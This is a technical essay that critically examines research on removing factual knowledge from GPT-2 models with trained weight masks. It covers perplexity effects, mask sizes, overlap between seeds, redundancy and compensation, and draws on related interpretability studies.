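A model can only forget facts it knew, and GPT-2 small probably didn't know many of these. A perplexity of 162.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6%, and the correct word starts at an average rank of about 45. Petroni and colleagues' standard requires the correct word to rank first, so GPT-2 small probably failed it on many of the target facts from the start.

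A high perplexity doesn't prove that the model lacks the target knowledge either. "A district is a" can continue with "region", but also with "place", "part" or "small", and even a model that has learned the word's meaning would spread its probability over many such continuations. The perplexity of "region" therefore depends both on the model's knowledge of districts and on how well its predictions match WordNet's choice of words.

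After removal, the correct word's average rank on WordNet falls to about 366, compared with 57 after random removal. This is a clear loss, but a rank of 366 is still in the top 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Perplexity averages 753, far below the roughly 50,000 of a uniform prediction. The remaining model still gives the correct word a much higher probability than a word picked at random, so the masks are more accurately described as weakening the model's preference for that word than as erasing the fact.

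It is also unclear exactly what the model has lost. *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* divides the ability to complete "The capital of France is" into a grasp of concepts such as France and Paris, of the relation between them, and of the structure of the prompt, including its language. Losing any of these could raise the perplexity of the answer.

The control facts have the same form as the target facts, so if a mask had damaged the model's handling of "an X is a type of Y", perplexity on them should have risen too. But the control set leaves out facts about the target entities, so it can't show whether a mask removed only the link between "district" and "region" or damaged the model's handling of the word "district" more generally.

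### How far the result depends on the settings

The effect also depends on how heavily the training weights suppression. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on two target groups with one seed, giving one of the losses a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. Tripling the weight on suppression raised perplexity on the target facts by 682.2 for one group and 24,350.6 for the other. Perplexity changed by an average of 0.0 on the control facts and +0.4 on ordinary text, and the subnetworks were about the usual size. Tripling the weight on control facts instead raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of only 80.9, and tripling the weight on ordinary text raised it by an average of 17.3.

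In GPT-2 small, a mask can sometimes suppress facts far more thoroughly than in the main results with no greater measured side effects. The typical loss of two thirds of the probability is therefore a result of one setting of the method, not a measure of how well the model's knowledge can be separated. Two runs are too few to show how often the stronger setting would work, and the large gap between their results suggests it would be no more predictable than the main setting.

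Results were similarly erratic when each weight began with a 75% chance of belonging to the subnetwork instead of 45%. One run raised perplexity on the target facts by 26,081.5 and the other by 4.6.

Bayazit and colleagues also varied the part of the model that a mask can reach, using four target groups and two seeds.

| Blocks open to the mask | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
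| All twelve | +242.7 | +11.8 | +1.3 |
| Top nine | +669.7 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Top six | +870.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Top three | +1,185.0 | +4.2 | +0.4 |

Searching all twelve blocks suppressed the target facts least, damaged knowledge of the control facts most, and in at least one run made the model better at the target facts. Bayazit and colleagues take this as a sign that the lower blocks hold representations that knowledge in general depends on. They chose to search the top six blocks because the results were close to those for the top three while covering more of the model.

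Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. A mask over all twelve blocks can remove weights from only the top six, so the larger search included every good mask for the top six, but training didn't find one. The poor result for the whole model therefore shows a weakness in the search, and it doesn't rule out that the lower blocks contain weights specific to the target facts.

### Larger models

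For the larger GPT-2 models, Bayazit and colleagues tested the "communication", "location" and "representation" groups with two seeds. The table compares the average rises in perplexity with those for the same groups in GPT-2 small, where they used three seeds.

| Model | Target facts before removal | Target facts, trained | Target facts, random | Control facts, trained | Control facts, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
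| Small | 168.3 | +379.0 | +24.2 | +0.7 | +17.0 |
| Medium | 97.0 | +255.6 | +32.1 | +2.5 | +9.2 |
| Large | 101.1 | +5,779.9 | +6.8 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| XL | 75.4 | +536.5 | +1.6 | +3.2 | +0.1 |

The method works on average in all four models, but it failed in one run. For "communication" in GPT-2 medium, one seed raised perplexity on the target facts by 282.3 and the other lowered it by 2.5. For "location" in the same model, the two seeds raised it by 48.0 and 816.3. In GPT-2 large and XL, every run at least doubled the perplexity.

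The strongest result is for "representation" in GPT-2 large, where the two seeds gave rises of 3,042.2 and 23,685.0. With the second seed, the correct word typically ends up only about twice as likely as under a uniform prediction. The model has therefore lost almost all of its preference for that word, which is the closest any of these results comes to forgetting in the usual sense.

The rise is far smaller for XL than for large, so it does not grow steadily with model size. The two seeds differ so widely that repeating the experiment could easily change the order of the models. The training also differed, with more steps and smaller batches of control facts for the larger models.

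In GPT-2 small, removing weights at random damages control facts far more than the trained masks do, which is good evidence that training protects those facts. This advantage shrinks in medium, disappears in large and is reversed in XL, where random removal does almost no harm. Losing about 1% of the maskable weights at random apparently does less damage in larger models. The trained masks for XL raise perplexity on control facts from 30.8 to 34.0, so the correct word loses nearly a tenth of its probability. Bayazit and colleagues call side effects of this size negligible, and they are small next to the eightfold rise in perplexity on the target facts. But the number of weights removed can't explain them, since random masks of the same size barely affect the control facts. Some of the weights that the trained masks select must matter for other relational knowledge too.

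### Masks over weights and masks over neurons

A neuron mask has one entry for each input to a matrix, and removing an input zeroes all the weights attached to it in that matrix. Bayazit and colleagues trained neuron masks on the same ten groups in GPT-2 small and compared them with random sets of neurons at the same sparsity.

| Facts | Removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
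| WordNet | Trained weight mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| WordNet | Trained neuron mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet | Random neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Trained weight mask | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Trained neuron mask | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| ConceptNet | Random neurons | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

Neuron masks suppress the target facts more strongly than weight masks when measured by perplexity, especially on ConceptNet. On WordNet the advantage is small, and it disappears when measured by rank. The correct word there falls by an average of 289 places with neuron masks and 321 with weight masks.

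Neuron masks damage other knowledge much more than weight masks do, raising perplexity on control facts by 30% on WordNet and 42% on ConceptNet. Stronger suppression of the target facts doesn't explain the difference. On the "communication", "location" and "representation" groups, the two kinds of mask raise perplexity on the target facts by nearly the same amount (396.0 for neurons and 379.1 for weights), but neuron masks raise perplexity on the control facts by 22.3 and weight masks by only 0.7.

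Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. If the target facts share neurons with other relational knowledge, removing whole neurons cannot erase the facts without also damaging that knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that single weights may also serve several purposes, but weights are finer units than neurons and could make the knowledge easier to separate.

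The results are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test it directly, and other explanations could account for part of the difference. The neuron masks remove about 5% of the maskable weights, three to six times as many as the weight masks remove. On ConceptNet, removing random neurons harms control facts almost exactly as much as applying the trained masks does, so the number of weights removed could explain all of the harm. On WordNet, the trained masks do nearly three times as much harm as random ones, so the number of weights removed can't explain all of it.

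A weight mask also gives the search much more freedom. In the upper six blocks of GPT-2 small, it has about 42 million adjustable entries, while a neuron mask has roughly 32,000. This makes the search more likely to find a mask that lowers the probability of a dozen words and happens to preserve everything else that is tested. Weight masks could therefore perform better in the comparison even if single weights were no more natural a unit of knowledge than neurons.

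The loss weights also matter here. When Bayazit and colleagues tripled the weight on ordinary text in the two-group test, the neuron masks raised perplexity by 297.5 on the target facts and by only 3.9 on the control facts. Perplexity on ordinary text still rose by 2.9, well above the strictest limit for choosing a checkpoint, and none of the settings they tried produced a neuron mask that they counted as valid. But a different loss weight should not have helped the control facts this much if superposition made it impossible to separate the two kinds of facts by neuron. A longer search over settings might narrow the gap further.

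### Other wordings of the same facts

A mask that removes a fact should make the model worse at recalling it however the question is phrased. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with the masks for "communication", "location" and "representation" in GPT-2 small, measuring perplexity on 20 templates they had not used in training. These templates reworded the relation and changed the format of the subject and object, but remained grammatical. With the weight masks, perplexity on the target facts rose by 492.4, 684.9 and 916.4, respectively. On control facts, also in new wordings, it changed by 3.0, −33.0 and −6.9. They conclude that the result holds for other styles of prompt.

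For the same groups, perplexity rises by a much larger percentage in the wordings used for training than in the other wordings, though the absolute rise is smaller. In the trained wordings, it rises from 168.3 by an average of 379.0, so it more than triples. In the other wordings, it rises from an average of 3,231 by an average of 697.9, or 22%. The correct word keeps about a third of its probability in the trained wordings and about four fifths in the others.

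The starting value of 3,231 is an average over the three groups, so the proportional rise could be much higher than 22% in one group and lower in another. Perplexity can't have doubled in all three, however, because the average rise would then be at least 3,231.

The missing comparison with random masks matters more. On the trained wordings of these three groups, random removal raises perplexity by 14% on average, not far below 22%. Its effect on the other wordings could be larger or smaller. Without that figure, the rise on the target facts is weak evidence that the masks affect the facts themselves and not just the training sentences.

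The control facts provide some support for Bayazit and colleagues' conclusion. Perplexity on them starts at 2,368 in the new wordings and falls by 0.5% on average, so the masks still affect the target facts more than others. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that perplexity on the control facts doesn't rise here because it starts so high.

That also makes the test hard to interpret. A perplexity of 3,231 means that the correct word typically has a probability of 0.03%, so even the intact model hardly expressed the facts in these wordings. Some templates may also be much worse than others. If Bayazit and colleagues averaged the perplexities directly, the few worst templates would dominate the result and could hide a large effect on wordings that the model handles well. Results for each template, or for only those with a starting perplexity close to that of the trained wording, would be more informative.

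The neuron masks had a larger effect on the target facts in the new wordings, raising perplexity by 866.8, 941.6 and 1,928.9, an average increase of 39%. But they were again less selective. Perplexity on control facts fell by 325.0 with the masks for "communication" and rose by 284.5 and 654.5 with those for "location" and "representation".

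## How small are the subnetworks, and do they belong to single facts?

In GPT-2 small, the masks remove an average of 1.4% of the maskable weights for WordNet and 0.9% for ConceptNet. Each block has about 7.1 million weights in its matrices, with 4 × 768² in the attention sublayer and 8 × 768² in the MLP layer. The six maskable blocks have about 42.5 million in total, so the average WordNet mask removes about 595,000 weights, or roughly 0.5% of all the model's parameters.

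The WordNet groups average 14 facts, which gives about 42,000 weights per fact. A typical ConceptNet mask removes about 382,000 weights for 37 facts, or roughly 10,000 per fact.

### Groups of related facts, never one alone

Bayazit and colleagues trained every mask on a group of related facts, so the counts per fact are averages. The mask for "location" doesn't show which weights, if any, the model needs for (district, IsA, region) but not for the other 18 facts in the group.

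If each fact had its own weights, one would expect larger groups to need larger masks. The table gives the averages over three seeds.

| Group | Facts | Share removed | Weights removed | Weights per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 11 | 1.6% | 680,000 | 62,000 |
| representation | 12 | 1.9% | 807,000 | 67,000 |
| magnitude | 12 | 1.0% | 425,000 | 35,000 |
| change | 13 | 1.6% | 680,000 | 52,000 |
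| communication | 16 | 0.8% | 340,000 | 21,000 |
| statement | 16 | 1.8% | 764,000 | 48,000 |
| location | 19 | 1.0% | 425,000 | 22,000 |
| fruit | 36 | 0.8% | 340,000 | 9,000 |
| sun | 36 | 0.8% | 340,000 | 9,000 |
| swimming | 40 | 1.0% | 425,000 | 11,000 |

The three ConceptNet groups, at the bottom of the table, have two to three times as many facts as most of the others, but their masks are among the smallest. Mask size also depends on the random seed. For the 16 "statement" facts, the smallest mask removes 0.8% of the maskable weights (340,000) and the largest removes 3.7% (1.6 million).

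One possible reason is that the facts in a group depend on the same weights. The ConceptNet facts share subjects, with an average of 12 per group, so their masks remove about 32,000 weights per subject. In WordNet, where every fact has a different subject, the figure is 42,000. These two numbers are much closer to each other than the counts per fact are, as one would expect if the masks mainly disrupted the model's handling of the subject words.

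The training could also produce this pattern by itself. If the program averages the suppression loss over the group, suppression counts as much in the total loss with 11 facts as with 40. The sparsity penalty is also the same, so the total loss doesn't particularly favor selecting more weights for a larger group. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training masks for one, two, four and eight facts from the same group. Bayazit and colleagues didn't do this, though they split a set of facts in half for a test on question answering.

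### Larger models remove more weights

In GPT-2 XL, the masks remove only 0.7% of the maskable weights. This is a smaller share than in GPT-2 small, but of a much larger total. XL's vectors have 1,600 entries, so each block contains about 30.7 million weights.

Bayazit and colleagues say XL has 42 blocks, but it has 48. The parameter count confirms this, since 48 blocks and the token vectors add up to nearly 1.56 billion parameters, while 42 blocks would give less than 1.4 billion. The upper 24 blocks hold about 737 million weights, and a mask removes about 5.2 million of them. The next table compares the four models on the "communication", "location" and "representation" groups, which average nearly 16 facts.

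| Model | Maskable weights | Share removed | Weights removed | Weights per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 42.5 million | 1.2% | 0.5 million | 33,000 |
| Medium | 151 million | 3.6% | 5.4 million | 350,000 |
| Large | 354 million | 1.8% | 6.4 million | 410,000 |
| XL | 737 million | 0.7% | 5.2 million | 330,000 |

The masks remove at least ten times as many weights from each of the three larger models as from GPT-2 small for the same groups of facts. The averages for GPT-2 medium and large also obscure big differences between groups. In GPT-2 large, the masks remove about 14.5 million weights for the 16 "communication" facts and only 1.4 million for the 19 "location" facts.

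Subnetworks may contain more weights in larger models because of how the loss penalizes size, so their sizes don't show that larger models spread each fact over more weights. Adding 1% of the maskable weights to the subnetwork raises the loss by 0.03 in every model, but that 1% is 425,000 weights in GPT-2 small and 7.4 million in XL. Each added weight raises the loss about 17 times less in XL, so the penalty for including weights that contribute little is weaker. Penalizing the number of weights instead of the percentage would allow a fairer comparison between models.

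### What the search can reach

The same problem affects the comparison of different layers in GPT-2 small. The previous section gave the effects on perplexity when Bayazit and colleagues applied the mask to all the blocks, or to only the top 75%, 50% or 25%. Sparsity rose from 95.6% to 99.2% as they applied it to fewer blocks.

| Blocks open to the mask | Maskable weights | Sparsity | Weights removed | Share of weights in all twelve blocks |
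|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 84.9 million | 95.6% | 3.7 million | 4.4% |
| Top nine | 63.7 million | 97.3% | 1.7 million | 2.0% |
| Top six | 42.5 million | 98.6% | 595,000 | 0.7% |
| Top three | 21.2 million | 99.2% | 170,000 | 0.2% |

The share of weights removed falls by a factor of 5.5, from 4.4% to 0.8%, but the number removed falls by a factor of 22, because each percentage refers to a different total. The 170,000 weights from the top three blocks would give a sparsity of 99.6% if measured against all the weights in the top six blocks, and 99.8% against all twelve. Sparsity figures are comparable only when they refer to the same set of maskable weights.

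These counts also show that the masks for the top six blocks are larger than necessary. The masks for the top three blocks suppressed the target facts more strongly and did only slightly more damage to control facts. For a group of 14 facts, 170,000 weights is about 12,000 per fact, less than a third of the usual figure.

The wider searches could also have chosen these smaller masks but did not. The number of weights in a mask therefore depends on which weights the search covered and how well it worked, and is at best an upper limit on how many weights one must remove to get the effect.

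### How many weights should a fact need?

Estimates of how much information a model can store suggest a much smaller number. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using controlled datasets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They found that language models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is stored as an 8-bit integer. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store 14 billion bits, which they consider more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

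In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most

$$\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}.$$

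If each weight stores 2 bits, the answer to a fact with a single-token object would fit into about eight weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would fit into four or five. The WordNet masks remove about 42,000 weights per fact, more than 5,000 times the eight-weight estimate. At 2 bits per weight, a whole mask of 595,000 weights could hold about 1.2 million bits, enough for the answers to about 76,000 such facts. WordNet's training set of control facts has only 9,751.

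The gap grows if one counts only the information that the masks remove. On average, the masks lower the log-probability of the correct word by 1.1 nats (1.6 bits). For 14 facts, that is about 22 bits, which 11 weights could store. A model must also store something that links each answer to its subject and relation, but this would add dozens of bits per fact rather than tens of thousands.

The masks almost certainly contain far more weights than are needed to store only their target facts. This doesn't prove that most of those weights are irrelevant to the facts, because the capacity estimates are averages, calculated by dividing a model's total knowledge by its number of weights. A single fact can depend on many more weights than its share.

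A simple kind of memory shows how this can happen. Suppose a matrix has to turn each of 768 input vectors *k*ᵢ into a particular output vector *v*ᵢ. If the input vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the matrix

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{768} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

does this perfectly. When it receives the input *k*₃, for example, all the other terms cancel out and it returns *v*₃. The matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, or 768 for each pair of vectors. But each pair generally contributes a little to every weight in the matrix, so it has no separate place of its own. If GPT-2 stores facts in a similar way, a fact could easily depend on tens of thousands of weights, each of which also helps to store many others.

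The 2-bit limit also describes what a model can store under favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the amount depends on training length and data quality, among other things. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text and knows most of the target facts poorly, so it may use its weights much less efficiently than their models did.

But some of the gap must come from the search itself. If an average WordNet mask contains as many leftover weights as masks trained without the suppression loss (0.5%), subtracting them leaves about 27,000 weights per fact.

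The subnetwork's size also depends on the settings. In a small test by Bayazit and colleagues, raising each weight's starting probability of belonging to the subnetwork from 0.45 to 0.75 increased the average share of weights removed from 0.5% to 1.1%. In another, with the sparsity weight fixed at 1, the masks removed 1.5% when the suppression loss had the largest weight and 3.1% when the loss on ordinary text did. Each test kept the target facts and the model's weights the same, so differences in how the model stores the facts cannot explain this variation.

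### Masks for one fact at a time

Elhelo and colleagues adapted the method to single facts in newer models, with a separate mask for each fact and each way of asking about it. They masked whole attention heads and MLP neurons rather than individual weights. They found masks that largely spared other facts, so masking can work on a single fact, not only on a group of related facts.

They don't list how many heads and neurons the masks contain, but one of their comparisons allows a rough estimate. In a version of the experiment where masks for different question formats could share components, they compared the overlap between masks with the overlap between random sets of neurons from the same layers. The random sets had an overlap of 0.004, which means that the neurons they shared made up 0.4% of all the neurons in either set. If two random sets each contain a share *p* of the neurons, their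 expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

An overlap of 0.004 therefore corresponds to a share of about 0.8%, assuming that the random sets were as large as the masks and that the neurons were spread evenly over the layers. If the neurons were concentrated in a few layers, random sets would overlap more, and the masks would contain less than 0.8% of the neurons.

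One of the models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, has 42 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, about 602,000 in total, and 0.8% of them would be around 4,800 neurons. Each neuron has 10,752 weights, so a mask for one fact in one question format would switch off roughly 52 million weights, nearly 90 times as many as a typical WordNet mask in GPT-2 small.

Most of this difference probably comes from the size of the model and the decision to remove whole neurons. The neuron masks for GPT-2 small are a closer comparison. They remove 4.7% of the maskable weights for an average of 14 WordNet facts. The masks for single facts remove a share about a sixth as large. If mask size were proportional to the number of facts, that share would be a fourteenth as large. But the models, facts and losses all differ, so the comparison can't show how a mask would shrink if its target group had fewer facts.

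The size penalty affects these masks too. Elhelo and colleagues multiply their sparsity loss by 10, so selecting another 1% of the neurons raises the total loss by 0.1. This penalty is stricter than the 0.03 in the GPT-2 study, although the other losses are on a different scale.

In Gemma-2-9B, the masks in this version of the experiment contained no attention heads. The penalty may explain this, so the result doesn't show that the model recalls facts through its MLP neurons alone. Elhelo and colleagues compute the penalty by adding the share of heads selected to the share of neurons selected. Because Gemma-2-9B has only 672 heads, selecting one head increases the penalty as much as selecting about 900 neurons. The mask could therefore leave out a head that contributes a good deal to recalling a fact.

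## Does the search find where a fact is stored, or one of many ways to disrupt it?

If GPT-2 keeps a fact in one particular set of weights, repeated searches for that fact should end at roughly the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues checked this with nine masks for GPT-2 small, using three random seeds for each of the "communication", "location" and "representation" groups. A new seed changes the random numbers in the search but not the model, the target facts or the losses. Overlap is again the share of the masks' combined weights that all of them contain, here calculated for three masks at a time.

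| Masks compared | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, three seeds | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Three groups of facts, same seed | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

The average mask here removes 1.2% of the maskable weights, or about 510,000. Three masks for the same facts together cover about 1.3 million weights, of which roughly five in six are in just one mask and only about 49,000 are in all three. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model may contain several knowledge-critical subnetworks for the same facts.

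### How much overlap would chance produce?

If three masks each contain a random share *p* of the weights, their expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{p^3}{1-(1-p)^3}.$$

For *p* = 1.2%, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.005% if the masks were spread evenly over the six blocks. The observed overlap is more than 700 times that.

However, Bayazit and colleagues found that the masks were densest in the attention sublayers of the seventh and twelfth blocks, the first and last blocks the search could reach. One attention head in the seventh block and two in the twelfth stood out. Masks concentrated in the same small area will share more weights by chance, even if the weights within that area are chosen at random. The next table gives the expected overlap for three simplified cases.

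| Location of each mask's weights | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all six blocks | 0.005% |
| All in the attention sublayers of blocks 7 and 12 | 0.4% |
| Half in one 768 × 768 matrix, half spread evenly | 3.8% |

The last case shows that crowding could in principle explain the whole result. The masks would have to remove 43% of the weights in a single matrix, since three random masks of that density would overlap by 10%. The attention output of the last block is a candidate because the overlap there is higher than elsewhere, at about 10% across seeds and 12% across groups of facts.

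But the overlap everywhere else would then be close to zero, whereas Bayazit and colleagues describe it as similar to the low overall figure. For chance alone to produce even a 1% overlap within a matrix, each mask would have to remove 16% of the matrix's weights, over ten times the average density. The masks therefore probably share more weights than chance would produce, though how many more is uncertain. The overlap between the baseline's random masks, which match the trained ones module by module, would give a much better estimate of the overlap expected by chance.

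### The same facts or any facts

Masks for the same facts overlap barely more than masks for different facts. If a large part of each mask were where the model stores the target facts, masks for the same facts should overlap clearly more. The shared weights seem to be useful for suppressing any of these groups of facts, all of which consist of "an X is a Y" statements.

One weakness of the comparison is that only the masks for different facts share a seed. A shared seed could push the searches towards the same weights, for example by giving a weight the same noise early in training. That would raise the overlap between masks for different facts and could hide a real difference. A fairer test, using the same nine masks, would compare masks that differ in both facts and seed with masks that differ only in seed.

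### Combining the masks

Bayazit and colleagues also removed combinations of three masks from the model. In one test the masks had different seeds, and in the other they had different target groups. The final version of their paper gives identical weight-mask figures for both tests. Separate experiments would not produce the same perplexities to one decimal place, so at least one set of figures must be in the wrong place. The first version gives different figures for the test across seeds. The table shows the changes in perplexity from both versions.

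| Weights removed | Share | Version | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1.2% | both | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| In any of three masks | 3.1% | first | +4,013.3 | +31.0 | +5.3 |
| | | final | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| In at least two | 0.5% | first | +84.8 | +8.9 | +1.4 |
| | | final | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| In all three | 0.1% | first | +10.6 | +6.6 | +2.4 |
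| | | final | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

The paper's first version is the safer source for the test across seeds, because the final version gives the same figures for this test as for the test across groups. Those figures more likely belong to the test across groups, although Bayazit and colleagues may have rerun the test across seeds. The two versions differ on the effect of removing the weights that appear in at least two masks, so that row is weak evidence. In both versions, removing every weight that appears in any of the three masks suppresses the target facts five to eleven times as strongly as removing one mask, measured by the rise in perplexity, and removing only the weights common to all three has very little effect.

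The 0.1% of weights that all three masks share therefore seem to matter for the model's predictions in general, and are not where it stores the target facts. In the first version, removing them raises perplexity by 6% on the target facts, 9% on the control facts and 6% on ordinary text. On ordinary text, this does slightly more harm than removing ten times as many random weights, which raises perplexity by an average of 1.9 for these groups.

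A full mask removes these same weights and about 460,000 others, yet raises perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.4. Removing the additional weights must therefore offset most of the harm from removing the shared ones. So at least part of a mask's precision comes from training it to remove a combination of weights whose side effects nearly cancel.

Each mask preserves other knowledge only when it is used alone. Bayazit and colleagues point out that removing all the weights in three masks has side effects about as large as removing the same number of weights at random.

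If the final figures do come from the test across groups, they also give reason to doubt that each mask is specific to its own group's facts. A group's own mask multiplies perplexity on its facts by about 3.3, and adding the masks for the two other groups raises this factor to nearly 13. Perplexity on the control facts rises by a factor of only 1.6. The other groups' masks would then harm the target facts considerably more than they harm the control facts, perhaps because no mask was trained to preserve the facts of other target groups.

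### Removing more weights and putting some back

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether their subnetworks might be spurious, meaning that removing one suppresses the target knowledge only because of the exact combination of weights removed. They removed further weights at random from the remaining model in steps of 0.5%, with five random seeds. If the suppression depended on that exact combination, removing more weights should bring some of the target knowledge back.

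Perplexity on the target facts fell only slowly for "representation" and "location", but it fell more for "communication". The "communication" mask raised perplexity by 166 when about 1% of the weights were removed, but by only 60 once the total removed reached 8%. Measured in log-probability, about half of the suppression had disappeared. Bayazit and colleagues accept that this mask may have overfitted to a particular configuration, though perplexity on the facts was still higher than after purely random removal.

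They then restored weights at random to the remaining model, in steps of 0.1%. Perplexity on the control facts and on ordinary text rose at first and fell only later, even though every step brought the model closer to the original. They conclude that the masks had slightly overfitted to the maintenance losses, though not to suppression. The same balance would explain this result, because restoring an arbitrary part of a mask undoes some of the changes that had offset each other.

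The test is good evidence against very fragile suppression, at least for two of the three groups. It is less sensitive than it looks, because removing more weights also damages the model, which can raise perplexity on the target facts while the original suppression weakens. The two effects could cancel out and leave the curve flat. The test also doesn't distinguish removing a stored fact from robustly disrupting access to it. If a mask blocks the path between "district" and "region" in many small ways, removing random weights elsewhere won't reopen it, wherever the model stores the association.

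### Can a mask create what it seems to find?

A mask can give a network an ability it was never trained to have. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) showed that masks could make untrained image classifiers far more accurate than chance without changing any of the weights they kept. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large network with random weights contained a subnetwork that recognized images about as well as a trained ResNet-34. The random weights had learned nothing about images, so the ability came from the search's choice of which weights to keep.

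The same could happen in a search for facts. There are roughly 2 to the power of four million ways to remove 1.2% of GPT-2 small's maskable weights, and the search needs only one that makes a dozen predictions worse without affecting the tested alternatives. It could do this by combining thousands of tiny effects, even if the model had no separate place for those facts. Different seeds would then give different masks, which is what happens in practice.

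Suppression differs from creating an ability, because a mask can lower the probability of "region" after "A district is a" only if training had raised it. A successful mask therefore acts on something the model learned. But the objection concerns the mask's selectivity, and the search could create the ability to tell a dozen target prompts apart from thousands of similar ones.

The held-out control facts provide a better defence. A mask that merely fitted its training sentences would not be expected to spare other statements, but the masks in GPT-2 small spare the held-out ones on average, which shows that the protection generalizes. The evidence that suppression generalizes is much weaker, because the target facts have no such test set and the masks have only a modest effect on new wordings.

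Searches with different seeds tend to produce masks that are densest in the same layers and heads, which would be unlikely if any combination of weights served equally well. The search evidently responds to something in GPT-2's structure. But the masks are also concentrated in similar places for different facts, so the pattern is better evidence of how the model produces this kind of answer than of where it stores a particular one.

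A comparison with random weights, like the one Cao, Sanh and Rush made for linguistic tasks, would help in the search for subnetworks that express facts on their own. It would test whether 0.2% of an untrained model's weights could also be selected to produce the right dozen words. The comparison doesn't suit suppression, because an untrained model has no knowledge to suppress.

### Several copies of the same fact

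Redundant storage, in its simplest form, does not easily explain the low overlap. If GPT-2 stored several copies of a fact, each seed might find a different one, but any intact copy would be enough to produce the answer. Every successful mask would therefore have to disable all the copies, which should increase the overlap.

Two masks that share few weights can more easily suppress the same fact if they remove different steps of one computation, because breaking any step disrupts the result. They can also do so if many weights each add a little to the score of the right word. Each mask can then remove a different part of the total, weakening the fact without erasing it.

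The combined masks fit this second possibility fairly well. In the test across seeds, one mask multiplies perplexity on the target facts by about 3.3. If the effects of three masks on log-probability simply added up, together they would multiply it by 34. The first version's figure for the combined masks corresponds to a factor of 25. If the model had complete backup copies, we would expect each removal to do little until the last one, which would do most of the damage. This is only a rough check because the calculation uses averages over three groups. The training also selected each mask for being effective alone.

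Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, found the pattern that backup copies would produce in MLP neurons. They start with "knowledge neurons", which a scoring method identifies as contributing to a fact, and group those that are strongly connected. They keep a group only if activating it is enough for the model to express the fact. They call a set of such interchangeable groups degenerate knowledge neurons, an idea they introduced in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023).

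In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the right answer by 9.3% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with two groups, suppressing one group lowered the probability by 7.9%, and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. Two independent effects of that size would have lowered it by only about 15%, so each group must largely make up for the loss of the other.

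The result depends heavily on how Chen and colleagues divide the neurons, though. When they used *k*-means, a standard clustering method, the corresponding average losses were 34.4% for some groups and 38.9% for all. With that division, the groups barely look interchangeable. Their own method also selects groups that can express the fact alone, which helps find redundancy where it exists but makes it hard to say how common redundancy is.

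In the 2025 conference version, Chen and colleagues distinguish degeneracy from simple redundancy, because the neurons that store one fact also help to store others. To remove a fact completely, a weight mask would have to disable every group of neurons that stores it, and the maintenance losses protect the other facts that those groups help to store. This might be one reason the masks usually weaken facts instead of removing them, but nobody has shown that the weights in the masks correspond to these groups.

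### Compensation after damage

A model can also make up for lost parts without having stored a fact twice. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts it knew. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer before and after the change.

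Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which lower the score of the leading answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after the damage. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer had contributed 10 points, removing it would lower the final score by only about 3. At layer 23 of 32, these responses accounted for 92% of the variation in what later layers did.

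McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a part as unimportant just because removing it has little effect. Their results also show why compensation is poor evidence that the model stores a second copy of the fact. The late MLP layers normally lower the correct answer's score, and after the removal they restore some of it by lowering it less, which they can do without storing the fact. The attention layer that compensates might use another copy, or it might read the same stored information by another route.

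A trained mask has to work despite such compensation, because the losses measure the output of the whole damaged model. The search will therefore favor weights that are hard to compensate for, or remove the compensating weights as well. Either can put weights in the mask that are far from where the fact is stored. GPT-2 small is probably affected, since earlier work found that some of its attention heads act as backups for others, although the task in that work involved names in a sentence rather than stored facts.

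A further complication is that in some newer models, each layer partly reverses the update that the previous layer added to a token's vector, even when nothing has been damaged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring updates is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

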